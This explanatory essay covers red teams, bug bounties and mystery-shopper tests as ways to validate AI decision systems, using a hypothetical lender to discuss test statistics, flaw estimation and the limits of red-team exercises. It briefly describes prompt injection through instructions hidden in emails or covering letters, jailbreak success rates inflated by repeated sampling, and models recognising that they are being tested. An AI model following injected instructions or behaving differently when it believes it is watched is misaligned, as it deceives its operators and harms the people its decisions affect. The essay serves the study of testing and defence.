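# Red teams, bug bounties and secret-shopper tests as ways to validate AI decision systems

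## What are these three methods, and what does validating an AI decision system mean?

Red teams, bug bounties and secret-shopper tests are three ways of looking for faults in a system by probing it from outside. A red team is a group assigned to attack or challenge a system, plan or judgement to expose its weaknesses. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet published rules. In a secret-shopper test, also known as mystery shopping or covert testing, a tester poses as an ordinary customer or applicant, or submits a query that looks ordinary. Armies, software companies and shops developed these methods for their own purposes. Lenders, employers, hospitals and public agencies now use AI systems to make, or help make, decisions about people, and it is an open question whether the same methods can show that those systems are fit for the job.

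Here, a "flaw" means a condition or behaviour of a system that allows a violation of its safety, security or fairness policy, whether or not anyone attacks it. For example, a credit model that gives lower scores to everyone from one district for no good reason has a flaw, even if no fraudster ever exploits it.

### The system under test

An AI decision system uses a model's output to decide, or strongly influence, what happens to a person or case. The term covers the model and the data, rules and staff around it.

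Suppose a lender makes personal loans. A model trained on past customers' repayment records estimates the probability that each new applicant will default. The lender's software immediately approves the loan if the estimate is below 5 per cent and refuses it if the estimate is above 20 per cent. Applications in between go to loan officers, who see the estimate and the file and decide for themselves. The AI decision system consists of the model, the old repayment records, the two cut-offs and the officers.

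Jurisdictions differ on how much a score must influence a decision before the score itself counts as the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to banks but grants no loans. It held that producing the score is already an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The presence of bank staff made no difference because a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as Law360 reported in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, uses a narrower test, which covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement under that rule requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant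 information, and has the authority to change the result.

The lender's officers could meet all three Californian conditions on paper and still approve whatever the model recommends. The European reading is more useful for validation, because an applicant whom an officer refuses because of a bad score has the same complaint as one whom the software refuses alone.

### Why accuracy does not settle fitness

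Verification checks that a system matches its specification, while validation gathers evidence that the system is fit for its intended use in its real setting. An engineer who confirms that the lender's software calculates the score by the documented formula and applies the cut-offs at 5 and 20 per cent has verified it. The lender may still be rejecting hospital staff on rotating contracts who would have repaid in full, because the people who wrote the specification didn't consider such contracts.

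The distinction is much older than current AI. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa place red teaming within the established discipline of software testing, verification and validation. One of their comparisons is automatic braking. The software must handle slick roads and unexpected pedestrians, and engineers must also test that the real vehicle behaves as the design assumed.

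Developers of predictive models usually offer a different kind of evidence, accuracy on held-out data. They set aside some past cases before training, have the trained model predict the outcomes, and compare its predictions with what happened. This is a sensible way to check whether the model has merely memorised its training records, but it covers only past cases whose outcomes somebody recorded.

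The held-out cases may stop resembling the people applying, for example if the lender's records come from branch customers and a new phone app brings in younger customers with irregular incomes. A rise in interest rates can also make those cases a poorer guide, even if the same kinds of people apply, because the same income now covers less debt.

Applicants also respond to the model. Once they learn that a low card balance on the day of application improves the score, some will borrow from a relative, clear the card for a week and apply. Their data then look like those of careful borrowers, but their ability to repay hasn't changed. Held-out records from before anyone knew the trick don't include any examples of it.

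The missing outcomes are harder to deal with. Suppose 1,000 people applied last year, the lender approved 600, and 30 of those defaulted. The default rate among approved customers is 5 per cent, but the lender doesn't know how many of the other 400 would have repaid, because it never lent to them. If all of them would have repaid, the default rate for all applicants would have been 30 in 1,000, or 3 per cent. If none would have, it would have been 430 in 1,000, or 43 per cent. The lender's own records are consistent with any rate from 3 to 43 per cent. A model can therefore predict the 600 very well and be badly wrong about the 400, who are the people with reason to complain. The lender could learn more by approving a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse, or by finding out how refused applicants repaid loans elsewhere. Sending in invented applicants could show how the lender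 treats people, but not whether it predicts repayment correctly, because invented applicants never repay anything either.

Officers also affect decisions in ways that the model's held-out accuracy doesn't measure. In one branch, they may follow the score in every borderline case, so that the human review adds nothing. In another, they may overrule it whenever an applicant writes a fluent covering letter, which adds a criterion that no one has tested.

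### Where the methods come from

Red teaming began in war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s. The term's meaning has since broadened, and Mateski (2009), in *Red teaming*, collected nine definitions, most of which share an adversary's or a contrarian's point of view. The Defense Science Board, in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), sorted the Pentagon's red teams into surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates and sources of independent judgement. At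 the lender, a surrogate adversary would try to get a fraudulent application approved. A devil's advocate would argue against using the model at all, and a retired credit manager with no stake in the project could supply independent judgement.

Red teaming in computing grew out of time-sharing, which let many users work on one machine at once in the 1960s. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe early RAND "penetration studies", which tried to get round the security controls of these machines. By 1972 a US Air Force panel had reported that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they tried to break into existing systems. One such team, from the Air Force and the research organisation MITRE, broke into the Multics system at MIT in the early 1970s. A man who worked on Multics recalls on the history site Multicians that the team handed him his own password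 on a slip of paper. These exercises led to modern penetration testing, the trade of breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission. The boundary between penetration testing and AI red teaming is still unsettled, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out, and so is the boundary with bug bounties.

Bug bounties come from commercial software. *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (Fisher, 2021) traces them to the company Hunter & Ready in 1983, but the model for later programmes was Netscape's "Bugs Bounty" of October 1995, for a test version of its web browser. A sceptical mailing-list post, *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), records the rules. A security bug earned $1,000 if nobody had found it before, if Netscape could reproduce it, and if it was severe "as defined by Netscape". Finders of lesser bugs might get a mug or a polo shirt. A company spokeswoman told the Associated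 Press, in *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, that the aim was to "harness the intelligence of all the people out there on the Internet". Bounty hunters are still paid per bug, as Ellis and Stevens describe in *Bounty Everything*, and the conditions for payment vary greatly between companies. A programme's valid-report rate is the share of submitted reports that the organisation confirms as real flaws. A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, prosecution and bans.

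Secret shopping comes from retail and civil-rights work rather than cybersecurity. The trade association MSPA Americas, in *Mystery Shopping* (2020), says it became a standard business practice in the early 1940s. That date is uncertain. Chamberlain, the marketing director of a mystery-shopping trade association, wrote soon after its founding in 1998 only that the method was more than 40 years old. The civil-rights history is better documented. Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, describe community groups in the 1950s that sent pairs of testers to ask about the same housing. This method, the paired test, compares the outcomes of two cases that are alike in everything relevant except one trait, such as race. Campaigners and enforcers adopted it in the 1960s, and in 1977 the US housing department ran the first national study, with 3,264 paired tests in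 40 metropolitan areas. The US Department of Justice has sent out its own testers since 1992 through its *Fair Housing Testing Program*. Some pose as borrowers to test compliance with the law against credit discrimination, so a lender like the invented one could already be receiving such visits.

Some security tests resemble secret shopping, but the tester poses as an attacker instead of an ordinary customer. In an unannounced penetration test, the defenders do not know that the intruder works for their employer. In simulated phishing, a company sends its own staff fake scam emails to see who clicks.

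### How they differ

| | Red team | Bug bounty | Secret-shopper test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A chosen group, in-house or hired | Anyone who accepts the published rules | Trained testers, or software that submits invented cases |
| Does the tested party know? | Managers do; staff may not | It knows that outsiders are looking, but not who or when | It may expect tests, but cannot tell which case is one |
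| What earns the reward | Skilled work, with most credit for weaknesses exposed | The first valid report of a flaw | A completed test, whatever its outcome |
| Where the cases come from | A search for failures | A search for failures | A sample, if the aim is to measure; a chosen target, if the aim is to enforce the law |

The row on rewards matters because payment affects which results get recorded. A bounty hunter who tries 300 applications on the lender's model and finds nothing wrong earns nothing, and has no reason to write down the 300. A secret shopper gets the same fee for a polite approval as for an insulting refusal, so the uneventful visits stay in the record, and they are needed to work out how often the lender goes wrong. Searching for failures is still the better way to find a rare and serious one, which a sample of ordinary cases would probably miss.

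Secret-shopper tests fall on both sides of the last row. Turner and James contrast research testing, which needs representative samples and fixed procedures, with enforcement testing, which documents how one landlord treated particular people and can adapt to the circumstances. A court needs the facts of the case, while a regulator who wants to know whether lenders in general discriminate needs a representative sample.

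Secrecy is also a matter of degree. Quirk's, a market-research magazine, reports that retailers had moved to continuous mystery shopping by the 1970s because employees who knew that a shopper might visit took more care with every customer. This improved service but made it harder to measure how employees behave when they don't expect a test. AI testing has a related problem called evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes, whether or not it says so, that it is probably being tested.

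### What security testing can usually assume

Borrowing methods from security can make them seem more scientifically settled than security experts would claim. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that metrics about what works in the field are "very, very hard to come by". Even so, security testers can usually count on having an agreed definition of failure, a fault that others can reproduce, and a patch, while testers of the lender's system often can't.

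Someone has to choose a standard before a tester can report a breach of it. In military computing, that standard can be precise. Under one basic rule that MacKenzie and Pottinger describe, a user with secret clearance may not read a top-secret file, and security has failed if the user does. Failure was less clearly defined in commercial software. *Bugs Bounty??* doubted that Netscape's marketing department would agree on what a security bug was, so it argued that one browser feature violated the Orange Book, a Defense Department standard. Failure is harder to define for the lender, which expects to refuse some people who would have repaid, so one such refusal doesn't prove that the system failed. One critic may object that approval rates differ between two districts, and another that people with the same score default more often in one district than in the other. If residents of the two districts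 differ in how often they repay, fixing one of these problems can easily cause the other.

Spring and Bawa would object on the point of reproducibility. They argue that ordinary software has always had intermittent faults, and they cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaw led to several deaths in 1986. The flaw was a race condition, an error that appears only when operations happen to run in the wrong order. They are right that erratic behaviour is not new, but the lender's problem is different. Its model may return the same score for the same file every time, while two officers reach opposite decisions on that file. A gap in approval rates also exists only across many decisions, so an engineer who reruns a single application will not see it.

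Finding a flaw does not guarantee that it can be patched. The Air Force panel of 1972 judged that patching the holes its tiger teams used was difficult, expensive and probably futile, and proposed rebuilding the systems around a small, protected core. Many later software flaws could be repaired locally, but the lender has few such repairs available. If it raises the refusal cut-off from 20 to 25 per cent, it will lend to more people who repay and also to more who default. If it retrains the model to treat contract workers better, the scores of people who never complained will also change, and the evidence that the old version was fit for use will no longer cover the new one.

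## What does a test prove if it finds flaws, or finds none?

One confirmed failure proves that a system can fail, but not how often it does. Suppose the lender's software reads each applicant's income from uploaded payslips, and a red team finds a number format that makes it record ten times the true amount. The lender still doesn't know whether that format appears on one real payslip in fifty or one in a million, because the team searched for a payslip that would cause an error and used the first one it found.

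### Searching and sampling

*Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) separates two goals of software testing. Debug testing looks for defects so that programmers can remove them. Operational testing measures how reliable the software already is, so testers must pick cases at random from an operational profile, a description of how people use the software. At the lender, a debug tester would try torn, foreign or handwritten payslips. An operational tester would draw 1,000 of last month's applications at random and check the recorded incomes by hand.

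If the operational tester finds 20 misread payslips, the lender can estimate a failure rate of 2 per cent. If the debug tester submits 50 odd payslips and the software misreads 20, the 40 per cent rate reflects the tester's skill at choosing payslips as much as the quality of the software. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe this sort of red teaming as an "existence proof". It isn't a measurement, but they consider it valuable because it can reveal problems that nobody had thought of.

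Random sampling requires many cases if the answer has to be precise. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the number of cases, n ≥ (z/d)² × p. Here p is the estimated failure rate, d is the margin of error the tester will accept in either direction, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. To estimate a rate near 2 per cent to within half a percentage point, the lender would need almost 3,100 applications.

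About 90 per cent of the time, a random sample of 1,000 applications will miss a flaw that affects only one in 10,000. A red team that knows about document fraud might find it in an afternoon. But a long list of flaws can still be of little value, because fixing twenty that each affect one application in a million does less good than fixing one that affects one in a hundred.

### How much 300 clean cases prove

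Suppose the lender checks 300 randomly chosen applications and finds every income correct. Let p be the chance that the software misreads any one payslip. If the cases are independent, the chance of 300 correct readings in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p is 2 per cent, that chance is about 0.2 per cent, so an error rate that high is hard to believe. If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent, so a clean result is to be expected.

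The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have a 5 per cent chance. For n cases, that value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 clean cases, the bound is about 1 per cent.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who report or read about operations without complications. For smaller samples, the rule gives a figure that is somewhat high. For 20 clean cases it gives 15 per cent, while the exact calculation in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives 13.9 per cent.

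The 95 per cent confidence describes the procedure. If the lender's true rate were 1 per cent or more, fewer than one in twenty such checks would come out clean. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 1 per cent. Nor is 1 per cent a best guess, since the true rate could be zero. But a lender with 50,000 applications a year could pass the check and still misread nearly 500 of them.

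The same arithmetic applies to tests of language models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. On a published set of 313 test prompts, the model would have a 73 per cent chance of giving no harmful answers. Reducing that chance to below 5 per cent would take about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets that the paper reviews has 2,100.

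The bound also depends on whether the checkers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the detection was. If the lender's checkers catch only half of all misread payslips, the bound doubles to 2 per cent. The checkers can't spot refused applicants who would have repaid, so no number of clean files puts a bound on how often that error occurs.

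A bound for all applicants also does not carry over to each group. If 15 of the 300 work on rotating contracts, the exact upper bound for contract workers is 18 per cent. A lender that wants a 1 per cent bound for contract workers needs about 300 of their applications.

### When attackers choose the cases

Suppose instead that a red team submits 300 forged payslips and the software catches every one. Dividing 3 by 300 gives 1 per cent again, but it is hard to say what this would be a percentage of. The forgeries are not a sample of real applications, nor of future forgeries, because the next forger will not pick a method at random from the ones that failed. A forger who finds a method that works will use it every time and perhaps sell it, so the success rate of forgeries can go from zero to nearly 100 per cent in a week without any change to the software.

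The attempts aren't independent, either. A good red team learns from each rejection and adjusts the next forgery. A lazy one may make 200 of its 300 payslips from one template, and if the software recognises the template, those 200 count as little more than one trial.

Testers can get a meaningful rate by defining a population of attacks beforehand and sampling from it at random. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a "probabilistic threat model" that specifies what counts as success, how the attackers' goals are distributed, and what resources and information they have. The rule of three then applies to that population, but real attackers may use attacks outside it.

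### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

If two teams search separately, their results can still provide some evidence about flaws that both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from wildlife biology. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later make a second catch. If few animals in the second catch carry marks, the population must be large.

Suppose two independent teams examine the lender's system. The first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The first team therefore found 40 per cent of the flaws the second team found (12 of 30). If it also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, the system has 100 in total. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap: 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 undiscovered.

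The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the system really has 200 flaws, 50 easy to find and 150 hard. The first team finds 30 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, and the second finds 20 easy and 10 hard. If the teams search independently, we would expect them to have 12 easy flaws in common, and there is about an even chance that they have no hard ones in common. In that case, the lender sees the same figures as before, 40, 30 and 12, and estimates 42 undiscovered flaws when there are 142. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) explains that, in general, the harder something is to catch, the less it appears in the data, so flaws that neither team could ever find leave no trace.

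Teams can also cause the opposite error by dividing up the work. If one concentrates on payslips and the other on credit scores, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimate will be too high. The estimate also depends on what the lender counts as the same flaw. One team may report that the software misreads Polish payslips and the other that it mishandles commas in amounts, though both reports may describe the same flaw. If the lender decides that three more pairs of reports match, the overlap rises from 12 to 15 and the estimated total falls from 100 to 80.

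*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested the method on documents with known defects. Software professionals at NASA had separately inspected requirements documents, including a 17-page document for a cash machine that contained 29 defects. The researchers estimated the total number of defects from the findings of every possible group of inspectors, then compared each estimate with the true number. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use, which counts against the two-team calculation above. With four or five, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5 to 16 per cent.

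More recent work on AI agents found that the method can fail without warning. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used overlapping logs to estimate how many actions all of them had missed. In a live set-up that lost records by itself, the 95 per cent interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. The interval contained the true count only 19 per cent of the time in a simulation that made record loss a fifth more likely for actions that one of the three logs couldn't see. It was barely wider than before, so an auditor who looked only at the estimate would have had no reason to doubt it.

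A count of remaining flaws also doesn't show how many people will encounter them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. They divide the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports, so six such defects in 200 reports give 3 per cent. They call this an upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect, but it is a bound only on average. In their simulation with 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 per cent of samples. If the lender's 200 reports are all complaints, the 3 per cent is only the share of future complaints that would concern a new defect. To get the chance per applicant, the lender must also count the applicants who had no trouble.

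*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the same calculation to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with generated inputs. Hamlet and Taylor had argued that however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, the result gives no degree of confidence that none exists. Böhme countered that rarely seen behaviours provide some evidence of how much remains unseen. In trials on six programs, the estimates had fairly low bias, even though the fuzzer based later inputs on earlier ones that had looked promising. But the result is a probability per fuzzer input, and customers don't use software the way a fuzzer does. Bug bounties are worse suited to the calculation, because a programme that pays only for the first report of a bug discourages the duplicate reports the calculation needs.

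### When repeating a test gives a different answer

Engineers usually confirm a bug by running the same input again. That works less well if the system's output is partly random. Suppose the lender uses a language model to summarise borderline files for its officers, and for one file the model invents a missed payment in one run out of 50. Ten runs of that file have an 82 per cent chance of missing the fault, so ten clean runs after a repair are weak evidence that the repair worked. It takes 149 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. For such a system, reproducing a result means getting a similar failure rate under the same conditions.

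If the model's supplier releases a new version between the report and the rerun, 149 clean runs can't show whether the report was wrong or the update removed the fault. The lender needs access to the old version to find out. It also can't combine 150 clean cases from one version with 150 from the next to claim a 1 per cent bound for either.

Repetition can also make a weak attack look strong. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from an experiment by Huang and colleagues on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and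 a rival method on 31 per cent, but they picked the most promising of 392 outputs per request for their own method and had only one output per request for the rival. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests 50 times each to an older open model, with its randomness set high, at least one attempt succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests.

Software that judges the outputs can also distort a comparison. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' worked examples, two systems each fail half the time, and the software judges 80 per cent of each system's outputs correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it reports average failure rates of 46 and 60 per cent.

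A red team that reports 12 flaws should also report how many attempts it made, including the ones that failed. Readers should react differently to 12 flaws from 200 attempts than to 12 from 20,000. They also need to know how many attempts were really different from each other, how many times the team repeated each one, how many hours it spent, what access it had and when it decided to stop. The report should also include the system's version and settings and the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often left the calculation of success rates unclear, and that correcting the figures afterwards was usually impossible without detailed logs.

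### From a few hundred tests to very rare failures

Researchers have recently tried to learn more from a limited number of tests by measuring how close a model comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model will respond harmfully to each test query. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and use it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Forecasts this precise can justify a closer look, but the margin of error is wide for a decision about release.

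Small risks also accumulate over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to estimate the probability for a single query. Testers alter the model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers much more often. They sample from this version and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Five hundred ordinary samples would have only a 5 per cent chance of containing a harmful answer at that rate. Testers outside the company will rarely have the necessary access to the model's internals.

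Both methods still depend on the choice of queries. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same population as the test queries, and don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Their approach would suit the lender's summaries better than its credit scores. A credit model that always returns the same score for the same file either fails on that file every time or never does, so repeated runs give no warning that a failure is near.

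## How is an AI system red-teamed, and what do the exercises find?

Before an exercise begins, the organisation that owns the system and the people who will try to make it fail agree on what to test and what counts as a failure. After the tests, the organisation grades the findings, repairs what it can and tests again. The lender described earlier uses a payslip reader, a credit model, language-model summaries and loan officers. Suppose it also receives a nightly feed of missed payments from a credit agency and lets refused applicants appeal.

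### Planning the exercise

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise testers to start from the harm a failure could do and work backwards to its possible causes. For example, the lender could pay out on a forged application, or refuse a woman because the agency's feed has attached her namesake's missed payments to her file. A team that began with a list of known attacks on language models might find a way to get a forgery approved, but it would have no reason to look for the namesake problem, because that involves no attacker.

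The team then writes a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what they want and what they can do. Microsoft's version can include people with no bad intent. For the lender, the threat model might include a forger with a good template and 50 attempts, an employee who sells approvals, and an honest nurse who photographs a crumpled payslip.

Cybersecurity teams also agree on written rules of engagement before testing begins. These rules set the scope, the limits on the testers, their legal protection and the timetable for disclosing findings, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025). The lender's rules would have to specify how staff will stop a test loan before any money moves, whether branch officers know about the exercise, and who can call it off.

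The choice of testers affects which failures turn up. In the six exercises that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reviewed, organisations used hand-picked experts, crowds or other language models. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Crowd testers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to look for failures that were easy to produce.

Experts can also be wrong about users. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One worked on a therapy chatbot. Psychologists had advised its developers, but some users were confused or annoyed when it gave them psychological questionnaires. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may be just as bad at predicting what a 22-year-old will upload from a phone.

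What a red team finds also depends on its access to the system. A tester who can only submit applications has the same access as a forger. A tester who also sees the scores can change one field at a time and see how the estimate changes. A tester who can read the code and the feed's records might find the namesake problem in an hour by searching for files that match on name and birth date alone. The lender could give one team an applicant's access and another team full access. The report should then identify which team found each weakness, because a forger can't exploit every weakness that an engineer can see.

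The definition of failure has to cover wrongly refusing something as well as wrongly allowing it. In ARIA, a pilot evaluation of chatbots by the US standards agency NIST (2025), a chatbot broke its rules if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. The lender's system would fail if it approved a forgery or refused a file that the lender's policy says it should approve. Testers should write down the expected result before they submit each case. Otherwise they may decide afterwards that a surprising refusal was reasonable.

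### Testing, grading and repair

The testers might start with payslips, which are easy to make, and vary the format, the currency or the quality of the photograph. They would also check whether text in a covering letter can steer the language model's summary. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe this weakness in an assistant that summarises emails. A scammer hides an instruction in a message, and the model may follow it because such models often fail to distinguish their owner's instructions from the text they are processing.

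To test the feed, the team could hold back one night's file and see whether the software stops, uses yesterday's records or treats every applicant as free of missed payments. To test the appeal route, a tester whose application failed because of a misread payslip would send in a corrected one. If the corrected income never reaches the model, the officer will see the old score and may well refuse again. Another tester could ring a branch, claim to be from head office and ask an officer to override a refusal. A test of the credit model alone would miss all of these failures, because the model can calculate correctly in each case.

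The lender grades its findings to decide what to repair first. Sinha and colleagues recommend weighing the size of a risk and the likelihood that someone will exploit it. This works for forged payslips, but it would put the namesake problem near the bottom of the list, because nobody would exploit it. Bullwinkel and colleagues have a better rule for such cases. They think a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it than when an attacker does. The lender could also search a year's records for doubtful matches. If it found 25 among 50,000 applications, it would know roughly how many people the flaw affects, which it can't learn from a search for failures.

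The people who find a flaw often leave the repair to others. On Microsoft Research's podcast, Tori Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's red-team operations, compared her team to an indicator light and the product developers to mechanics. Other staff measure how common a problem is. Some repairs are simple. Microsoft's testers found that an AI video service used an outdated component that could let a malicious file reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

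If the lender makes its forgery check stricter, the testers should resubmit the old forgeries, try new ones, and send in plenty of genuine payslips, because the stricter check may start rejecting those.

### How much to borrow from cybersecurity

Many exercises called AI red teaming would never look at the lender's feed or appeal route. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. The AI papers all described attacks on an AI component, but none reported the planning stage with the host organisation or a scan of the wider system for weak points. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised form of cyber red teaming, mainly because attackers look for the weakest point, whether it is in the model or in the software around it.

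One of Microsoft's red-team operations combined weaknesses in a model and in the surrounding software to extract users' private data. Microsoft's testers also found that simple methods often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, which usually require full access to the model.

Opponents want separate reporting centres and bounty programmes for AI, and fear that borrowing cybersecurity's practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field. They are partly right about repairs. Sinha and colleagues admit that many well-known AI weaknesses have no known fix, but reply that cybersecurity has faced this problem before. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix either, so the industry patches particular exploits and adds further layers of defence.

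Majumdar and colleagues also want AI testers to learn from cybersecurity, but they think red teaming should start before a system is built. They want a red team to challenge the decisions made at each of seven stages in the system's life, from inception to retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the job needs AI. During maintenance, it asks whether anyone would notice if the model gradually got worse. When the lender retires the model, the team might ask what happens to people whose appeals against its decisions are still open. Majumdar and colleagues concede that cybersecurity's methods may not transfer well, because AI systems behave probabilistically and their failures are partly social.

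A lender can learn more from cybersecurity about how to run an exercise than about what to look for. Any red team would benefit from written rules and a scope that covers the whole system. But a red team that works by imitating an adversary can easily overlook the woman who shares her name with someone else. The broader approach of Majumdar and colleagues would include her, but it makes the job so large that it is hard to say when a red team has finished.

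*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* raised a separate worry in 2024 that companies and regulators were using the vague term "red-teaming" to reassure people, a practice that verged on "security theater". None of the six exercises, which covered models from 2023 or earlier, led a developer to withhold a model, and it was often hard to tell whether the fixes had worked. But every exercise exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Releasing a model doesn't prove that the testing was for show, since the developer may have fixed the worst problems first. However, outsiders can't tell whether it did if it publishes neither the failures nor the results of a retest.

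The same review sorted 104 research papers by the kind of harm they studied. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaks of private information. A list of findings about the lender could include both kinds, such as misread payslips and the disputed gap in approval rates between districts.

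### Pressure from inside the organisation

A red team may also find less than it could because its employer doesn't want bad news. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described testing that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem is expensive and delays the release. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the defenders should win. Another tester's team broke into a weather-forecasting system through its back end, and furious managers ordered the attacks to stop.

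Red teams were often small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some testers worked through lists of banned words, one of which had 4,000 to 5,000 entries. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the firm aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

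One interviewee said that testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model became less creative and looked for faults where the training suggested they would find them.

The interviewees were 26 years old on average, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Ren and colleagues recruited them through social networks and personal referrals, so the interviews can't show how common such pressure is, but they are a reason to distrust a clean report. If a manager told the lender's red team to leave the appeal route alone, the report might contain no findings about appeals. Readers need to know what the team planned to test and what it dropped, as well as what it found.

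### What public exercises found

Some developers have turned to outsiders because their own teams are too small and their members too alike. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, thousands of people could attack language models from leading companies. "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale," Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, one of those companies, told CyberScoop.

The event's scale limited what participants could test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reports that they could complete only one timed task and that time limits pushed crowd testers towards harms that were quick to produce, so more complicated failures may have gone untested. The White House's *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) nevertheless presented the event as a demonstration that outside red teaming can be effective, while the organisers were still analysing the results.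 *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events to examine whether such exercises protect the public or use it as a resource.

The US Defense Department's pilot in military medicine was closer to a real decision system. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. They found over 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025).

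The 800 potential flaws average about four per tester. Nextgov doesn't report how many attempts the testers made, how severe the flaws were or how many were confirmed, so the 800 could include many duplicates or trivial errors. A comparison of models also can't show what happens when a tired doctor relies on a faulty summary. The department planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for testing future products. This would make the tests repeatable, but a model's score on them wouldn't measure how often it fails in a clinic.

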